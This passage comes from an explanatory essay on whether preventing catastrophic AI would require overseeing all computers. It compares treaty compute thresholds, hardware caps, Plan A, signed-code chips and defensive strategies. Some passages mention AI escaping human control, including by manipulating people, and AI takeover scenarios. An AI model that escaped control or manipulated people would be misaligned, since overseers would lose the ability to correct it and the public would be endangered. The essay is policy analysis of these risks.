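For a monitored run, the developer would have to hand over the code and give inspectors access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

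The ban on new models starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose the hardware limit to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore do a little unreported training, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

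Home computers are well below these limits. A gaming card would need about three years just to reach the level at which monitoring starts. Matching the speed of 16 H100s would take about 80 RTX 5090s, but the hardware limit also counts memory, and 40 of the cards would reach the memory limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the thresholds are meant to exclude most household and personal use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher (2025) said "we're not talking about gaming GPUs" in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft that set the limit at eight H100s.

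The treaty would also let people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using open-weight models that are already public, so the treaty restricts only large amounts of further training. This leaves a serious gap if one of those models is dangerous. They accept that once someone has trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need to control inference too, which would take more invasive measures. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement needs to be reassessed, because models have since found thousands of software flaws and settled long-standing mathematical problems.

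### How far the limits could fall

Scher and colleagues expect the limits to change. The treaty's technical body would test models from permitted training runs to track how capable a model can be made with a given amount of compute. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general could lower the limits on training or clusters immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could veto the change. The commentary on the draft already mentions a possible cut from 16 H100-equivalents to eight.

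The articles on training, chips and revision set no minimum for the limits. A fundamental change to an article's purpose would need a formal amendment, and extending the treaty to home computers might count as such a change. But the executive council also decides on amendments, so the same two governments could agree to the extension.

How soon they might want to depends on algorithms. Scher and colleagues use the common estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. The size of cluster that inspectors have to watch would then shrink threefold each year too. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, the limit would reach smaller machines after this many years:

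| New limit | Compute falls 3-fold a year | 1.57-fold | 1.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1 H100 | 2.5 | 6 | 15 |
| 1 RTX 5090 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| A fast phone (10^13 FLOP/s) | 7 | 16 | 40 |

Patel and Han measured the 1.57-fold rate in small training runs, and the 1.2-fold rate is an example of the rate that might remain under restrictions on research. The table assumes that 16 H100s are only just safe at the start. If the true threshold for danger is higher, governments would have more time, and if it is lower, the limit is already too high.

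Scher and colleagues agree that consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous" if the trend continued. But they are unsure whether anyone could monitor these computers, and they write that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". Their treaty instead tries to keep the required compute high by restricting research.

Article VIII restricts research on training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs, and on better AI chips and new ways to make them. The coalition would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled, which means researchers must report it for review, or prohibited. Member countries couldn't fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

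The commentary gives research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently as an example of what the coalition might need to add. It also mentions brain-inspired AI, the field where Byrnes expects someone to find a method that works on a single gaming card.

Enforcing these rules means watching people instead of computers. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

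Scher said in his talk that verifying the research ban was one of the plan's weak points. The draft's commentary concedes that a small project on a new kind of machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. If Byrnes is right, this is also the kind of project most likely to make home computers dangerous. The students in Bostrom's story who work out the forbidden physics illustrate the same difficulty in verifying a research ban.

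### Cogliati's much lower caps

Joshua Cogliati starts from the opposite end in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* and asks which computers are too weak to be dangerous whatever program they run. He ranks five machines:

| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Cogliati's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 2.5 × 10^4 | 64 kilobytes | Almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 8 megabytes | Probably safe |
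| Raspberry Pi 4B | 1.4 × 10^10 | 4 gigabytes | Unknown |
| IBM's Watson | 8 × 10^13 | 16 terabytes | Probably dangerous |
| A top-ten supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | 1,000 terabytes | Almost certainly dangerous |

He argues that the Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, has too little memory to run an AI that could escape. To escape, an AI would have to manipulate people, other computers or its physical surroundings. Manipulating people takes fluent language, but a list of 10,000 English words alone takes up about 76 kilobytes, more than the machine can hold. Nor could the machine store even a simple simulation of a cube with ten molecules along each side.

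His evidence is weaker for the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer. He argues that people have had that much computing power for nearly half a century without building a general AI, and that evolution hasn't produced general intelligence in a fruit fly's brain, which has roughly comparable resources. But the first argument can be misleading. In chess, home PCs were fast enough to match Kasparov years before anyone had the software to do it.

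Cogliati thinks supercomputers should be substantially weaker than Watson if people run AI programs on them. Because owners can combine many small computers into a large one, he suggests a safety margin of at least a factor of a thousand. Desktop computers would then have to be substantially weaker than a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. A high-end phone is 70 to 700 times faster than the Raspberry Pi, and MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips is about a million times the Pi's speed.

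Cogliati would stop the production of powerful chips and remove existing ones from the world. He would phase in the ban because an immediate one would cause chaos, and he thinks a black market might appear anyway. He says he would gladly swap his computer for one with 512 kilobytes of memory and a modem if that removed the danger from AI and nuclear weapons, though most people would probably be much less willing. He also points out that computing power helps protect people from other dangers, such as climate change.

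### What universal oversight would cost

Even the MIRI draft, which exempts home computers, would require large sacrifices. Scher and colleagues list the benefits of AI that people would forgo, losses for industry and investors, and the end of America's technological lead. In his talk, Scher compared AI with the chemicals that countries banned to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. Sales and share values aren't directly comparable, but far more money depends on AI.

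Supporters can reply that these drawbacks are small beside the catastrophe. An event that meets Bostrom's definition by deaths would kill at least 1.2 billion people. If oversight removed even a 0.1% yearly chance of such an event, it would save at least 1.2 million lives a year on average. This is a strong case for oversight if the 0.1% is right, but that figure, like the risk sum, depends on the chance per owner, which no one has measured.

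One objection is that overseeing all computation would threaten people's liberty, since they use computers for private letters, medical questions and political organising. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests to an AI is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. Bostrom argues that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. However, governments would have to act before anyone could be sure that the surveillance was truly necessary.

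A narrower system might record only which model ran, not what the user asked. Ansari notes that secure areas inside a chip could in principle confirm which model ran while keeping the request private. No rules yet require companies to offer this protection.

Oversight could also help a government crush its opponents, and a system able to stop any individual from acting might be very hard to remove. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone turned the system into a tool of lasting tyranny, the same risk calculation would give a chance of about 39% over 50 years. The 1% is as speculative as the one-in-a-billion figure.

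Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of tyranny, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. They suggest limiting the treaty's powers by sharing them among countries, defining them narrowly and making their use transparent. This is a reasonable defence of inspecting data centres, but it does little to justify a monitor in every home, which they don't propose.

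The draft treaty presumes that anyone who develops AI above the training limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. Other countries could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force, though the response would have to be proportionate. At the current limits, this rule is aimed at states and companies with large clusters. If the limits fell to what one gaming card can do, the same presumption and the same possible responses would also apply to hobbyists.

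### What governments could oversee now

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Scher hopes that most owners of smaller sites are companies, which tend to obey the law and employ people who might report violations. This would not help much with finding a person who keeps a single card at home.

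Chips could one day do some of the monitoring themselves. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop built-in controls that even a competent government couldn't secretly defeat. Manufacturers could then put them into new PCs, but hundreds of millions of older machines would remain in use.

Governments could already oversee a good deal of AI use through the companies that run models for customers. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they are running, and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. These companies count the tokens in each request, link requests to accounts, filter answers, limit how fast customers can use a model and suspend those who break the rules. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. A regulator could require such measures fairly soon,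 though commercial use doesn't prove that they are reliable enough to prevent catastrophes.

Nearly all of these measures depend on the request passing through a company's servers. When someone runs an open-weight model on an unsupervised home computer, Ansari writes, there is "no shared monitoring substrate at all". His fallback is to control the hardware, but the MIRI draft deliberately leaves home hardware alone.

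## Proposals that would avoid overseeing every computer

In 2026, AI safety writers on the forum LessWrong argued about whether keeping dangerous AI off home computers would require mass surveillance. The participant who started the discussion thinks a superintelligence could probably be trained on a laptop in principle. On this view, training is so inefficient today that governments could still slow AI down with measures about as light as nuclear safeguards, under which international inspectors visit declared sites and account for the uranium. Banning AI data centres or powerful chips might delay superintelligence by years or even decades, but preventing it for centuries would mean screening what happens on individual laptops.

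The main critic replied that people facing a choice between dangerous laptops and a surveillance state could instead "just stop Moore's law" and stop looking for more efficient algorithms. The critic agreed that governments would need drastic measures once a 2026 laptop could train a superintelligence, but thought this was more than 100 years away. Another participant thought that estimate was far too long, and pointed out that the machine needn't be a laptop. Hardware a hundred or a thousand times more powerful would still be too small to stand out as a data centre, and within 10 to 15 years it could probably train models better than today's best.

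### Freezing algorithms and chips

The argument for universal oversight depends on the compute needed for dangerous AI continuing to fall, and a freeze is an attempt to stop that. The critic models the freeze on the treatment of nuclear research. Scientists could do related work in computer science freely, but the authorities would visit anyone who published a way to double the efficiency of training.

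Another participant doubted that nuclear controls extend that far. Since the 1970s physicists have been free to study and publish ways of separating uranium with lasers. This research could one day make enrichment cheap and hard to detect, though it has not yet produced a cheap method. The authorities would probably step in only when someone tried to enrich uranium by the kilogram.

AI research would also be harder to suppress than nuclear weapons research, because many more people would want to do it in their spare time. The critic is about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, since independent researchers wouldn't develop dangerous AI any time soon. One opponent, like Steven Byrnes, expects that someone could find a far more efficient method through theory alone. In that case, ending the investment might barely slow the theoretical research, while removing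 the products and alarming demonstrations that would warn people. The critic concedes that a sudden breakthrough in training efficiency is possible, and that guarding against one might be worth a substantial loss of civil liberties.

Freezing hardware might also slow algorithmic progress. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guesses that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, so AI would advance at about a quarter of its present speed if that growth stopped. A forecaster from the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about an AI takeover, checked this with the team's model and found that if compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI able to automate coding would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030. If it stopped growing two years later, the delay would be only about a year, because the laboratories would already have most of the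 chips they needed. These dates are for the first such AI anywhere, so they don't show how long a gaming card would stay safe.

David Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, would go further and undo a decade of progress in AI chips. He thinks consumers would lose little except AI. This would also make any given training run take a hobbyist longer, which a freeze on large data centres alone would not do.

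A freeze only delays the need for universal oversight, though by more than a century if the critic is right, and it lasts only as long as governments enforce it. The critic expects that in most cases the stigma and the rules would eventually break down, and that people would then have less time than before because other sciences would have advanced.

### Chips that run only approved code

The critic also suggested that AI chips costing more than $1,000 should run only signed code, which would not require anyone to see what the owner was doing. The manufacturer would store a public key in each chip. An authority would approve a program by calculating a short fingerprint of it and signing the fingerprint with a matching secret key. Before running the program, the chip would recalculate the fingerprint and check it against the signature. Changing even one character would change the fingerprint,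 so the chip would refuse to run the program.

The critic pointed out that phones and game consoles already work this way and that few people mind. An opponent answered that no law requires them to, and that anyone who dislikes it can buy an unrestricted computer. The opponent thought the rule might be tolerable if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply.

A $1,000 limit would cover the RTX 5090, so the rule would apply to some home computers. The authority would also have difficulty deciding which programs to sign, because drawing game scenes and training AI both involve a lot of multiplying tables of numbers. If it approved a tool that let owners write their own code for the chip, owners could use that tool to train AI, so the authority would have to restrict programming tools as well. Older machines could still run any program.

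Signed code would avoid surveillance, but it would still be a form of universal oversight because the rule would cover every capable new computer. The critic would use the decades gained by a freeze to develop chips that protect privacy and still block dangerous programs.

### Plan A and the regulation of AI chips

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that people overestimate how oppressive chip rules would be. He is defending a plan he worked on, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. It is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team, which also wrote *AI 2027*, offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July.

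Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and either country could eventually remotely halt the chips in data centres. Alexander compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, keep the drug secure and record each sale, but he notes that a month's supply still costs $14 and that nobody calls the system a dictatorship. He expects the rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

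He also argues that people already accept closer surveillance for smaller benefits. Banks know whom their customers pay, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no data on their users' conversations.

Home computers would be exempt at first. Alexander says that linking many small chips together wastes most of their power, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, so no one could secretly assemble enough. Governments might cap and tax production of consumer hardware, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI, if production were on track to reach about twice its present level. Alexander expects it to reach that level in the mid-2030s if there is no economic explosion.

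The 5 to 10% estimate holds only for today's methods. If the compute needed to train such a model fell threefold a year for ten years, one or two computers in a million would be enough. The exemption for home computers is therefore safe only if algorithms improve much more slowly than that, or if the plan's ceiling on AI ability ensures that the models people can copy are harmless.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected most to the redesigned chips. One would accept restrictions only on hardware too powerful to run from an ordinary wall socket. Another asked how a chip could handle graphics but not AI, since both are linear algebra. Others answered that the rules need only cover chips specialised for AI, which run it much better than ordinary chips do. But a gaming card already does about three times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100. It lacks the H100's memory and fast links, so a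 redesign would have to limit those, and some gamers and scientists want both.

Plan A bans the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but requires companies to publish their research. The publication requirement is meant to let many companies in several countries keep up, so that nobody gains a decisive lead. A critic on LessWrong objected that the plan does nothing to stop researchers from finding and publishing a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which inspecting giant data centres would no longer help. The critic would instead restrict what researchers may publish, and cited the secrecy rules for military radar and nuclear weapons as precedents.

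Plan A's text concedes that any secret project could immediately use a new kind of AI, and that nobody could undo this. In one episode, quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, researchers propose a method that lets models learn new abilities while in use. The method would be a "huge gift" to covert projects, and the two presidents eventually agree to ban it. But a ban agreed after publication can't make the method secret again. Byrnes expects dangerous AI to learn while in use, as these models would.

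The plan's defenders reply that companies have less reason to race for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. They also expect governments to steer progress toward larger training runs, and toward improvements that don't spread easily, such as huge collections of training tasks. They argue that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could secretly use it against the other. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that people can ban frightening techniques only if they learn about them. In the comments on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team says that breakthroughs at low levels of compute have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

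The plan is fragile by its makers' own account. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The team member who commented on Zvi's post gave about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens before 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected by then.

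In the scenario described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the governments trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would equal the computing power of 225,000 H100s, based on the AI chips that existed in early 2026. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* discusses a criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips built during the slowdown "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to AI research if the deal broke down. The Plan A team is open to a version that limits compute more and algorithms less, which would also be easier to enforce.

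Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years, or longer if researchers hadn't learned to make AI safe by 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the interview, report that the pause could then continue indefinitely. The plan doesn't remove the need for universal oversight, since redesigning every new consumer chip would be a mild form of such oversight.

### Withholding models and findings

A powerful home computer is harmless if its owner has nothing dangerous to run on it. Developers can keep a model's parameters on their own servers, where they can filter requests and ban users. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and most of the strongest models of 2026 are closed.

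Restricting access to hosted models works only if nobody publishes an equivalent model. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its parameters are public. Restrictions can also cut off users they weren't aimed at. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

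Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that withholding models keeps dangerous abilities scarce for a few months at most. Keeping them scarce for longer would require licences for new models and limits on what researchers may share. They compare this with the 1990s, when the American government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. By then, home computers had become fast enough to run methods that researchers had published in the late 1970s.

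The politics in 2026 are just as difficult. Lawfare reports that the US Treasury Secretary said sanctions over Chinese open models were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Alexander thinks cost may limit open models even without restrictions. Recent ones cost over $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion. But distillation and better algorithms make it cheaper to catch up, so someone may be able to afford to release an equally capable model a few years later.

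Withholding findings could delay dangerous AI longer than withholding models. Google published the Transformer, and the critic of Plan A argues that most progress in AI has come from such free sharing. Stopping it would slow everyone down. But the critic supports secrecy only as a way to gain time, and expects human extinction within three years even if only the US and Chinese governments had a very efficient method.

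### Controlling physical inputs

Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs materials and equipment as well as advice. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. They point out that these measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

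Controls on materials could limit how many people are able to carry out an attack, even if many have a capable AI. If these controls stopped 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, they would reduce the risk as much as oversight that stopped 99%, without anyone having to inspect a computer. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that practical obstacles matter a great deal, at least for people without training.

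Screening DNA orders works only if every supplier does it. President Biden's executive order on AI included screening rules, but his successor revoked it. Laboratories that can make DNA themselves don't need to order it, and scientists built a working poliovirus from its published genome more than 20 years ago. AI could also help people find substitutes for controlled materials. Software attacks need no special materials, so input controls could remove the need for universal oversight only where biology is the main danger. Kapoor and Narayanan put no time limit on the protection these controls would provide.

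### Strengthening defences

Societies could make themselves harder to hurt instead of stopping attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents this as a complement to limits on AI's abilities. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives it a larger role. In *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, he proposes speeding up technologies that favour defenders and don't give more power to a central authority.

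He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers get an update that detects the new virus within a day of its sequencing. About 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, and the outbreak dies out in two months. The numbers are plausible. If each infected person would normally infect three others and clean air halves that, the figure drops to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent 60% of the remaining infections they would cause, it falls to

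1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96.

If each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average, every round of infection is smaller than the last. No single measure has to work perfectly, and nobody needs to know who made the virus. Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves, according to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

One commenter there objected that people don't build defences in advance. The commenter said that nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged, and that even Covid didn't lead to massive investment in preventing the next pandemic. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) answers a different objection, that AI would overwhelm any defence. He notes that in the scenario, AI cures cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet defenders benefit little from the same advances.

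The criticism of d/acc that Buterin finds most compelling is that strong AI may arrive within a few years, while defences take decades. He would first make people liable for harm their AI causes, and might also make owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment. If that weren't enough, he would create the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one to two years. Industrial AI chips would stop unless they received three signatures a week from international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would work for all such chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. He leaves out consumer hardware to avoid putting kill switches in laptops, so this fallback would not stop a dangerous AI that already runs on a laptop.

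Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should plan around the delay they already have. She calls it an adaptation buffer:

buffer = date when the ability is widely available − date when experts can clearly foresee it.

If experts foresee an ability six months before the first model has it, and models that run on gaming cards gain it a year after the first model, the buffer is 18 months. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting better or by delaying the release of open models. They would use the time to repair critical software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens has already begun.

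To explain why she rejects permanent restrictions, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* similarly concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough once models run on local hardware.

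Toner says the buffer is often only a couple of years, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive in that time. Some repairs, such as replacing a factory's controllers, take much longer. She is also much less hopeful about an AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. Successful adaptation removes the need to restrict that ability, but the next dangerous ability starts a new buffer.

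Kapoor and Narayanan favour the same approach but see politics as its main weakness. Many agencies and local bodies would have to pass laws, find money and cooperate. The American government does this badly, and it is much harder than ordering a few companies to hold back a product.

### Strong AI that guards against weaker AI

One reader of Astral Codex Ten wondered why anyone worries about home computers, since AI trained in giant data centres would always be far stronger than anything trained on a desktop. If so, the strongest systems could find software flaws first, spot new diseases and design treatments, so millions of people could safely own weaker ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, but only as one part of using an adaptation buffer.

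The response to the PHP flaws is the best evidence for guardian AI, and pathogens are its hardest case. The AI also has to be trustworthy, and its owner has to be willing to use it to protect everyone.

A guardian AI that did more than repair and advise could bring back the oversight these proposals are meant to avoid, because it might have to read people's data and block programs on their machines to stop an attack before it happened. In another online discussion, a participant asked why people call supervision by humans authoritarian but imagine the same supervision by a superintelligence as a utopia. A guardian AI limited to defence could postpone the need for universal oversight for as long as its lead lasts, but none of its supporters here says how long that would be.

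### Accepting the remaining risk

Some people accept that a catastrophe could happen and still reject universal oversight. One Astral Codex Ten reader thinks a chatbot might turn a few stabbings or shootings into bombings, but not often enough to destabilise civilisation. Others in the discussion noted that people can already kill many others with a car or a plane and rarely do. These comparisons are reassuring about bombs but much less so about pathogens, because a single successful attack could kill millions.

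Another argument for accepting the risk is that drastic controls can also end in disaster. Its supporters don't have to oppose every rule, and one of them considers some export controls and checks on chip buyers justified. Suppose universal oversight would prevent 90% of catastrophes but carry a 1% chance each year of creating a lasting tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Oversight would then be worth having only if the yearly chance of catastrophe without it were above

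1% ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1%.

By the earlier estimates for 100 million owners, oversight would be safer if each owner had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total yearly risk about 10%. If each owner's chance were one in 100 billion, the total would be 0.1%, and accepting the risk would be safer than oversight.
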